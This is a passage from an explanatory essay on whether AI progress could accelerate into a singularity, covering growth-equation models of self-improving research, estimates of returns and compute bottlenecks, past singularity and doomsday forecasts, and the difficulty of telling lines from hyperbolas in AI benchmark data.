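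But this kind of proof covers the hardest cases, and an AI system may never need to solve them. It could look for shortcuts in the cases it does need to solve, or settle for an approximate answer. A proof that some problems are intractable is therefore very weak evidence about whether better training methods can be found.

Arguments from selection and economic competition support bolder predictions but require more assumptions. Suppose two groups of AI-run companies start with equal numbers of chips. One reinvests enough to grow its stock by 50% a year, and the other by 10%. After ten years the first group owns about 96% of the chips. Without knowing how the AIs reason or what their ultimate goals are, an observer could predict that the companies that reinvest most will come to dominate.

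That prediction fails if a government limits the number of chips each company may own, or if one company takes over the others at the start. Bostrom thought economic reasoning could predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences, but he suspected there might be only one. He was also fairly confident a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics sets only the upper limit on that speed, and the rest of the prediction depends on the superintelligence's goals.

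Even when the assumptions hold, the result does not specify when the change will happen. If the first group of companies grew at 12% a year instead of 50%, it would need about 170 years to reach the same 96% share. Faster growers win in both cases, but a forecaster who knew only that principle could not tell whether it would take a decade or about 170 years.

We can learn even less about institutions from these limits. An elected government, a private company and a group of machines would all have to wait six minutes for an answer from Mars. Nothing in physics or the theory of computation favours one of them over the others.

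Physical limits rule out infinite AI capability, but they allow both the hyperbolic and the linear path from the earlier example, which reach level 32 about 58 years apart. To choose between them, a forecaster needs to know how much each improvement in AI helps with the next.

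## What can growth models predict when progress feeds on itself?

Growth models express how much each improvement helps with the next in an equation. The most common one is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the speed at the start. The returns exponent, r, determines how much a higher level speeds up further progress. Doubling A makes progress twice as fast if r = 1, about 2.8 times as fast if r = 1.5, and about 1.4 times as fast if r = 0.5.

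To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^r and add up the changes from the starting level, A = 1 at time 0. For any r other than 1, the result is

A = [1 − (r − 1)kt]^(−1/(r − 1))

At r = 1, the solution is exponential growth, A = e^(kt). Below 1, the bracket gets larger with time and growth is slower than exponential. At r = 0 it is a straight line, for instance. Above 1, the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at

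t = 1/((r − 1)k)

A becomes infinite at that date, which is the equation's finite-time singularity. The hyperbolic column in the earlier table uses r = 2 and k = 0.25 per year, so its singularity is at year 4.

With k = 1 per year, the exponent alone decides the date:

| Returns exponent r | Date of infinite value | Time to reach 1,000 times the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | 61 years |
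| 0.95 | never | 8.3 years |
| 1 | never | 6.9 years |
| 1.05 | year 20 | 5.8 years |
| 1.2 | year 5 | 3.7 years |
| 1.5 | year 2 | 1.9 years |

Only the middle column changes abruptly at r = 1. The curve never becomes infinite at r = 1 and does so in year 20 at r = 1.05, but the two curves reach a thousandfold rise (last column) only 13 months apart. The last column is more useful to a forecaster because nobody expects an infinite value in reality.

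### How errors grow

Suppose r is 1.5 and a forecaster estimates k as 1 per year when it is really 1.053. The forecaster then expects the singularity at year 2, but it comes at year 1.9. At year 1, the forecast level is 4 and the true level is 4.46, about 11% higher. At year 1.8, the forecast level is 100 and the true level is 361, 3.6 times as high. Under exponential growth, the same error in k would put the forecast off by only about 5% at year 1 and 10% at year 1.8.

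The forecaster's dates are much more accurate than the levels. The true curve reaches any given level less than six weeks before the forecast curve does. The forecaster can therefore predict well when A will reach 100, but not what A will be at year 1.8.

Errors in r distort the forecast more, especially when r is near 1. An estimate of 1.05 puts the singularity at year 20. If the true value is 1.1, it comes at year 10, and if it is 1, the singularity never comes.

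### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent can be built up from assumptions about how research works. The usual starting point is the semi-endogenous growth model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In this model research drives technology, but steady growth needs ever more researchers:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. At λ = 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the rate of progress. The term β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential.

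Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that A measures how efficiently AI software uses them. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is then the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

Ord shows that the returns exponent is therefore 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour supplied by better software outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next idea.

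Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose 2025 model is the basis for much of the later work, also assume fully automated research, but they define r as the ratio λ/β, which measures how software efficiency responds to research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain that r is 1 if doubling the research input doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. This ratio differs from the exponent, but both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, calls what happens above the threshold "foom" and what happens below it "fizzle".

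The singularity's date depends on more than the ratio. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the ratio is still 1.2, but the exponent is only 1.05, so at k = 1 the singularity moves from year 10 to year 20.

Most estimates of the ratio are above 1, but they are uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates a closely related quantity at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Within that interval, progress could quickly fizzle out or explode very fast. Ho and Whitfill themselves say that the empirical work so far has used flawed data and models.

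Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years if the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

In the growth equation, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value once nine-tenths of the time to the singularity has passed, for any r above 1. A curve that gets there in 1.5 years becomes infinite about two months later, so the tenfold figure comes from close to where the equation has to fail. The software improvement needed for a tenfold rise in the growth rate also depends heavily on the exponent. At 1.5, efficiency must rise a hundredfold, but at 1.1 it must rise ten-billionfold. Software may reach its limits long before that. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence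 explosion be?*, include the distance to those limits in their model, but they say they don't put much faith in their specific numbers.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With returns written as a power of A, all growth faster than exponential leads to an infinite value at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a product of the chosen formula. His main counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

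If A starts at about 2.7, it reaches about 15 after one year, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three. A eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite on every date because each squaring takes about eight months, however large A already is. A takes as long to go from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. At r = 1.5, each squaring takes less time than the one before, and the times add up to a finite total, so A becomes infinite within that time.

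Such an equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this form as early as 2003, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But the case is narrow, and Ord admits that growth would no longer follow this form if diminishing returns were slightly stronger.

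The generation time gives a much more general reason to doubt the singularity. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after one year. If each round instead takes a year and adds A² at the end, A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and 1,806 after four. If each round takes three months and adds a quarter as much, A is about 3.7 after one year and 3,200 after two. Shorter rounds bring the path closer to the continuous curve. But with any fixed generation time, only a finite number of rounds fit in before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A can't be infinite by then.

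A singularity requires the rounds to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Rounds that halve each time, as in Solomonoff's toy model, meet this condition, but rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. If the rounds shorten fast enough, A can become infinite even if each round adds the same amount. Otherwise there is no singularity, however large the improvement in each round.

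In practice the rounds probably can't shrink to nothing. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can currently take three months or more, although developers may be able to keep improving the same model after its main training. If each generation took three months and doubled A, A would rise sixteenfold every year, which is extremely fast but still a constant growth rate. Ord thinks it quite plausible that the growth rate will climb while AI removes the slow human steps, that growth will then settle near a much faster exponential, and that it will finally level off as AI approaches some limit.

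Forecasters should therefore be careful about inferring a singularity from rising growth rates. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continues, A never becomes infinite. Ord also points out that whether a singularity lies ahead depends on returns at levels nobody has reached, so measurements over a finite range can't show whether one will occur without strong assumptions about the formula. Such measurements are still evidence, and data on how quickly generation times are falling would add to it. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report those times.

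### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Eth and Davidson assume full automation in their model. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI already helps enough with research to sustain an acceleration. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another.

Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps improve software. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Existing software also has a direct effect, because it affects how hard the next improvement is to find. Acceleration is self-sustaining if, with outside inputs fixed, a 1% rise in software efficiency speeds up the discovery of improvements by more than 1% through both effects combined. In the simple growth equation, this total elasticity is r.

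To put numbers on the condition, they rearrange it into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- **The return to research** is about 1, because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and at this value a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points.
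- **The response of research effort to capability** is almost unknown.

The third factor must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to add about 15% to research effort. At that rate, seven points would roughly triple research effort, just enough to triple efficiency again.

Their estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. A rate of 15% a point would have produced about a ninefold gain. The fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's productivity at their tasks, whereas research effort includes computing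 power that AI doesn't speed up.

This is decent evidence that the loop was too weak over the period as a whole. But 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the true figure has been rising. Suppose the first eight points added 3% each and the last eight added 15.5% each. The total gain would still be fourfold and the average still 9%, but the loop would already have crossed the threshold. So they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

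The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues list other figures for the growth of software efficiency, including tenfold a year for all methods together and only 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models. With everything else unchanged, the tenfold figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 1.5-fold figure raises it to more than 40%, so 9% would fall short.

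Even a loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and give the example of two computing processes that are both necessary. If each uses half the resources and AI reduces one's use to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles, and the other process then limits further gains. Some software also has a natural ceiling. A program that already uses chips at 50% of their potential can at most double its efficiency.

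One experiment suggests that AI agents run out of easy improvements. Researchers at METR spent increasing amounts of money on agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped at a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing improvements for longer.

### Ideas get harder to find

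The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that no one has given good enough reasons to expect self-improving AI to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that ideas get harder to find, like fish in a pond where the easy ones are caught first and not put back. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because research spending rose enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

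The growth models already include this effect as β. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get steadily harder to find, if the supply of AI labour grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion allow for diminishing returns, so the dispute is about how steeply returns diminish and whether that rate stays constant.

His better argument is that evidence from one period can't support a claim about growth over many orders of magnitude. He makes it against Chalmers, who used the gap between Alan Turing and an average person to argue that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. The same argument applies equally to estimates of λ and β, which come from years when AI research still had some very easy gains left. Tadepalli mentions two that researchers have already used up, by removing duplicated text from training data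 and by correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

Suppose returns do get worse, so that r is 1.5 until A reaches 100, which takes 1.8 years at k = 1, and then drops to 0.5. There is no singularity, and the growth rate falls from then on, but A still reaches 400 at year 2 and 4,900 at year 3. Thorstad's objection therefore works well against an infinite value and against growth that continues indefinitely. It is much weaker against a very rapid rise that ends, and such a rise could overwhelm the institutions that must respond to it.

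Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and his example has the same tenfold limit as the ten-week research project. Such a limit holds when nothing can make up for the slow part. In Tadepalli's model, abundant work on automated tasks can partly substitute for scarce work on the others. With the amount of substitution assumed there, if AI could do nine-tenths of research tasks in unlimited quantity and people did the rest, research output could rise about 370-fold. This limit is far above tenfold, and it rises as AI takes over more tasks.

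### Can labour replace computing power?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether more research labour can make up for a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. Researchers who plan more carefully might choose better experiments and need fewer of them. But a new training method may need a large test however good the thinking behind it.

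The answer depends on how easily one input can replace another, which is called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for the earlier condition, λ > β, to apply. If σ is below 1, computing power limits the research effort, and extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu define an explosion strictly, as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms. With σ below 1, this would require ideas to become easier to find as research advances. They consider that fairly implausible, because it would also let a fixed number of human researchers cause an explosion without AI.

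Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Read directly, this gives σ = 2.58, so computing power and labour replace each other easily. But the leading AI models also grew. If useful experiments have to be close in size to those models, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model accounts for this and gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

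The data don't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The authors had a figure for research computing from only one company in one year, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. The disagreement is about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. In the second version, a fixed ability to extrapolate doesn't remove the bottleneck, because experiments still need more computing as models grow. AI researchers might get around it if they kept getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues judge the evidence mixed and call for more data.

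The bottleneck would also ease if companies bought more chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which in turn makes AI better. This loop could accelerate progress even if software alone could not, though it would be slower because chip factories and data centres take years to build.

### More labour or better minds

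In the equation with L = CA, doubling the number of copies of an AI researcher doubles the research labour. Tadepalli objects that this treats quantity as a substitute for ability. The standard growth model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord makes a similar point and calls the result an "efficiency explosion", because the AI systems in the model become cheaper to run but not more intelligent.

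Ord replies that the model might still give a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when this was the better use of their time. This argument is reasonable if AI can already do all the research as well as people can. Before then, extra copies can't help with tasks that none of them can do.

Tadepalli's model covers this earlier period by separating efficiency, the amount of work AI gets from each chip, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. Both must improve fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself. If capability lags, the tasks left to humans slow overall progress, and if efficiency lags, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The model estimates capability returns at 3.45, above the threshold of 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is the likely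 bottleneck, with returns of 1.07. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of the simulations.

That percentage depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for this rate produces an acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about ten. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training or experiments, so 49% would be too high as an overall probability if those shortages matter.

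Measuring intelligence directly would bring a different problem because, as Ord explains, whether progress looks exponential often depends on which of two reasonable scales one picks. Thorstad takes the fact that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings as evidence that intelligence lags far behind its inputs. But Elo ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is also exponential growth in those odds. A quantity that becomes infinite does so on a logarithmic scale too, but even that may mean little if the measure is narrow. For example, a system's average time between mistakes on one kind of task becomes infinite when it stops making them.

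### From an equation to a calendar

A growth model can predict dates only relative to when its assumptions come true. Whitfill and Wu's model starts from the invention of an AI that can fully replace human researchers. If r is 1.2 and k is 1 per year, the singularity comes five years after that, in 2033 if the invention comes in 2028 and in 2040 if it comes in 2035. Forecasters can't get the starting date from the equation, so they need other evidence, such as measurements of research speed. The AI Futures Model is one attempt to supply a complete timeline.

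Models that begin with full automation assume that people have stopped setting the pace, so they can't predict whether that will happen. They can still help predict whether progress would then accelerate. If λ is below β, progress would slow down year after year even if AI did all the research. Cunningham et al. and Tadepalli go further by stating conditions that researchers can check while people still do part of the work, but current data leave the answer open.

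The models apply most directly to speed after the change, where they can rule out some combinations of beliefs. Someone who expects a fixed generation time can't also expect a finite-time singularity, and someone who expects returns well below 1 can expect a lasting acceleration only if supplies of chips or labour keep growing. The models' numerical predictions of speed are much less dependable, because a small change in r can change the result a lot.

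Growth models contain almost nothing about the world after progress accelerates. They have no terms for governments or laws, and even economic output can diverge from the progress they model. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration more likely in the near term in narrow areas where computers can quickly check the results, such as software and mathematics. This could meet the condition for software efficiency without the wider economy accelerating to match.

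## How have past singularity dates fared?

The most famous date to come out of a growth equation was Friday, 13 November 2026, and it has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbola to them:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The denominator of von Foerster's formula reaches zero in mid-November 2026, which makes the population infinite. Von Foerster and his coauthors gave the date an error of 5.5 years either way, too large to justify naming an exact day. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who called the choice of day a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

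The mechanism was serious, though. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food until their numbers level off. But people can communicate and cooperate, so the paper suggested that a larger human population might protect its members better against natural hazards and therefore grow faster. This is a feedback loop much like the one in AI research, with a returns exponent of about 2.

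The curve fitted the past well, with a typical error of about 7%. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper's own forecast extended the curve only 4% beyond the last data point.

That 4% is misleading. On the fitted curve, population doubles fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years. Each doubling takes about half the time left, so most of the growth the formula predicts falls in those 69 years, for which there was no data.

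### Right about the level, wrong about the growth

The formula's later values are easy to compare with what happened (in billions of people):

| Year | Formula | Actual, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than 30 years, the real population was at or above the curve. Umpleby's list of follow-up papers in *Papers on World Population* includes "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy only around 1993, halfway to the predicted doomsday.

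But the growth rate had left the curve long before. The formula puts annual growth at 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the predicted date, which is 1.5% in 1960 and 3% in 1994. Real growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, as Shendruk (2026) also notes in outline in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, and fell to about 1.5% by 1994. So in 1994, the halfway point, the formula's population figure was almost exactly right, but its growth rate was twice the real one. Population had run ahead of the formula in the 1960s and 1970s, and slower growth didn't erase that lead until the 1990s. This may be why Sandberg dates the departure from the curve to 1970, more than 20 years earlier than MacEachern does.

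A quantity can stay on a hyperbolic curve for decades after the process behind it has changed, so anyone who uses a hyperbola to forecast AI should watch the quantity's growth rate as well as its level.

The process changed because people chose to have fewer children, which Cohen says von Foerster had not allowed for. It had been a loop in which more people produced better technology, which kept more people alive. Sandberg describes a similar, later model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which output per person stays at subsistence level, so extra output supports extra people. That assumption was reasonable for most of history, but it fails once families respond to prosperity by having two children instead of six.

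The other link held up better. The scientists concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would continue to feed people for at least three more generations. DeGeurin (2026) says in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that they were right that ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed.

Von Foerster and his co-authors made their headline forecast conditional, since population would approach infinity only if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They wanted to prevent that, and proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would cut the birth rate to about half. The global birth rate has roughly halved since 1960. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character about the paper, which makes his intentions hard to pin down. But he and his co-authors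 also claimed, without any condition, that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. A conditional forecast is also little help to someone who mainly needs to know whether the condition will hold.

Even the date was less certain than its small error suggests. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, also fits reasonably well. If the two curves agree for 1958, the original gives about 1.5 billion people for 1900 and the alternative about 1.8 billion. The usual estimate, about 1.65 billion, is halfway between them. The error of 5.5 years covers scatter around one chosen formula, but not the possibility that the formula is wrong.

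### One history, several futures

In 2001 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who both worked on the physics of sudden breakdowns, fitted curves to economic output and stock market indices as well as world population. Like von Foerster, they used a power of the time remaining until the singularity, but they added oscillations that get faster as the date approaches. They estimated the date as 2052, give or take ten years.

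They did not expect anything to become infinite. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, they describe a singularity as an idealisation that signals "a fundamental and abrupt change of regime". That is more sensible than an infinite population but harder to test, because someone has to decide what counts as a change of regime. The oscillations make testing harder still, because a forecaster can treat a slowdown in growth as a temporary dip instead of admitting that something is wrong, as a forecaster with a plain hyperbola would have to. When they published, population growth had already been falling for about 30 years.

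Robin Hanson looked at estimates of world output over two million years and came to a different conclusion. In work he published in 2000, he described the record as a sequence of exponential modes, each with its own steady growth rate. According to Sandberg, the modes match hunting, farming and industry:

| Mode | Time for the world economy to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
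| Industry | 6.3 years |

The economy grew about 250 times faster after the first change and about 140 times faster after the second. Another change of that size would make the economy double every nine to 16 days. Each change took less than one doubling time of the old mode, so the next should take less than about six years. Assuming that each mode lasts a similar number of doublings, Hanson expected the next change in the 21st century.

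This is a bold extrapolation from two transitions, but Hanson's steps fitted the data better than a hyperbola did. If growth followed a hyperbola, it would speed up gradually and give decades of warning. With Hanson's steps, growth can stay at an ordinary rate until shortly before the change, so a steady economy today would be no evidence against an approaching change.

In 2020 the researcher David Roodman returned to a smooth curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, but added chance to it. In his model, a larger economy tends to grow faster, and random shocks push it above or below that tendency. Unlike earlier fits, the model produces a range of possible histories, so one can ask how surprising the actual history is. Roodman fitted it to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and in the median simulation output became infinite in 2047. He did not believe this would happen and took it as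 a sign that the system is unstable. He also found that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted. Population departed from von Foerster's curve in the same direction.

Attempts to date the singularity from historical turning points are much weaker. Sandberg describes a formula by Gerald Hawkins that uses only five data points to date "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thinking. Each gap between steps is a quarter as long as the one before. The formula puts steps in 1543, 1926, 2021 and 2045, and the dates converge on 2053. No rule was fixed in advance for deciding whether a mindstep happened in 2021, so an admirer of the formula could point to ChatGPT, which came out a year later, while a critic could say that nothing happened.

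Theodore Modis and Ray Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from the same list of turning points. Modis found that an S-shaped curve fitted best, with the present about halfway up, so change should soon begin to slow. Kurzweil replotted the data and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Sandberg warns that such lists tend to favour acceleration because people remember recent events better and find them more dramatic.

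### Overdue, open or untestable

None of the dates that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil gave is the point at which a fitted equation reaches infinity.

Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century failed. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the range ending in 2030 has more than three years left. AI now surpasses people at some kinds of intellectual work, so whether Vinge was right depends largely on which abilities count. If superhuman intelligence means minds that drive progress without much human help, it had not arrived by May 2026, when people at Anthropic still chose most of the goals.

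Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045 in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. On his smooth curves, that is the year when people create non-biological intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. The curves don't change shape in 2045, and someone who thought a million times was enough would have picked an earlier year from the same data.

| Forecast | Date | Status in December 2026 |
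|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Before 2001, more likely than not | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Open, and disputed |
| Hanson, 2000 | During the 21st century | Open, and easy to recognise |
| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | 2042 to 2062 | Open for the economy, but population has moved away from the curve |
| Hawkins, 2002 | Steps in 2021 and 2045, limit in 2053 | Untestable without a definition |
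| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2045 | Open, but hard to measure |
| Roodman, 2020 | Median of 2047 | Open, with growth running low |

Solomonoff's model belongs in none of these categories, because it measures time from the point when machines come close to human ability. In the version Sandberg works through, the singularity follows less than five years later with one level of spending on AI, and about 21 years later with a hundredth of that spending. The forecast can't be overdue until people agree on when machines reached that point.

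The number of misses is limited evidence because most of these dates are still in the future, several are based on the same data, and nobody kept a list of everyone who made a prediction. The dates also refer to different events. A world economy that doubles every two weeks would be a far bigger change than AI taking over most AI research, and could come years later or never.

### Nordhaus looks for symptoms

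In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus took a more useful approach than extending a curve to a date. He asked what signs an economy should show if rapid progress in computing were about to make growth explode, then checked whether the economy showed them.

His tests depend on how strongly people substitute toward goods that become cheaper. If the price of computing halves and people buy three times as much of it, computing takes a larger share of spending, and its fast progress contributes more to overall growth. If they buy only one and a half times as much, its share shrinks, and slow sectors such as haircuts and housing increasingly determine overall growth. Rapid progress in one sector can therefore continue for decades without causing explosive growth in the whole economy.

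If computers and software can easily replace workers, the owners of this capital should receive a growing share of national income, the stock of it should rise relative to output, and productivity growth should pick up. Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative, and the few positive trends were slow, so he concluded that the singularity was not near.

Nordhaus's data come from before the current AI boom, so his answer is old, but anyone can run his tests again with new figures. Each test can fail on its own, so together they reveal more than a single curve that either fits or doesn't. They have a serious limitation for judging whether people still set the pace of progress, because they measure the whole economy. AI could take over the research in a handful of laboratories well before any effect appears in national statistics.

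### Straight lines and hyperbolas in AI data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of AI capability. The curves range from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and include a pair of separate lines and several smooth accelerations.

Two of the measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth in task length. The third measure combines several mathematics benchmarks. The fourth comes from WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

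A flexible curve can nearly always fit old data well, so the researchers tested the curves on data they had held back. They fitted each curve to results up to a certain date, used it to predict later ones, measured the error, then added the next data point and repeated. They mainly judged the curves on the six months after each cut-off. They also checked whether leaving out a single observation or, in some versions, a tenth of the data would change which curve performed best.

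Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single line fitted best, but there was only about a year of data from before the suspected change. On the other three, two straight lines fitted best overall, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

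A jump to a steeper line, rather than a curve that keeps bending upward, suggests that laboratories found a better method once. It doesn't require AI to be speeding up its own development. But on any one measure, several continuously accelerating curves also did well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

Six months of held-back data is too little to distinguish a line from a hyperbola, because the two start out close together. If an index is rising by ten points a year, a hyperbola with the same starting slope that becomes infinite after four years is only 0.7 points above the straight line after six months. The usual differences between one model release and the next could easily hide that gap.

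Held-back data can therefore show that one straight line is no longer good enough, but not which of the faster curves will continue. The pair of lines also wouldn't have helped a forecaster at the start of 2024, who had no way to know that a second line was about to begin. Three of the measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and laboratories have concentrated their training. Choosing which problem to work on is much harder to check, and progress there may not have sped up as much.

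### When a diverging rate is a real warning

Extending a curve towards infinity is a practical way to forecast failure in the study of how materials break, where Sornette did much of his work. A pressure tank gives off tiny cracking noises as its walls weaken, and a slope may creep faster and faster before it collapses. The slope's speed often grows in inverse proportion to the time left.

This gives a simple way to forecast when a hillside will collapse. Suppose it moves one centimetre a day on day 0 and two centimetres a day on day 10. Dividing one by the speed gives 1 and then 0.5, and a straight line through those numbers reaches zero on day 20, the forecast date of collapse. The forecaster can check this date on day 15, when the hillside should be moving four centimetres a day. If it is moving only two and a half, it is accelerating less than forecast and the forecast date should be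 later.

Some accelerating slopes turn out to be false alarms. In 2004 Agnès Helmstetter, Sornette and colleagues compared two slopes that had accelerated. One, on Monte Toc in Italy, slid into the Vaiont reservoir in 1963 and sent a wave over the dam that killed about 2,000 people. The other, La Clapière in the French Alps, sped up for decades until the late 1980s, then slowed without a catastrophic collapse.

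The same friction model fitted both slopes well. At Vaiont, faster sliding weakened the friction, which made the slope slide faster still, while at La Clapière it strengthened the friction. A forecaster who had only a well-fitting curve of past movement could have given both slopes a date of collapse.

Engineers can reduce this problem by breaking many tanks of the same design and counting how often the warning signs were wrong. There is only one world population and one history of AI, so forecasters can't count false alarms this way. They have to examine the mechanism directly, as someone in 1960 could have done by asking whether richer families were still having more children. In AI research, the equivalent of friction is how much harder each improvement becomes to find as the work speeds up. Current estimates of this difficulty are compatible with either slope.

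## How could anyone tell that people no longer set the pace?

AI research has no measure of speed as simple as tracking a moving hillside with a stake and a measuring tape. People also mean several different things when they talk about AI taking over the research.

### Definitions that come apart

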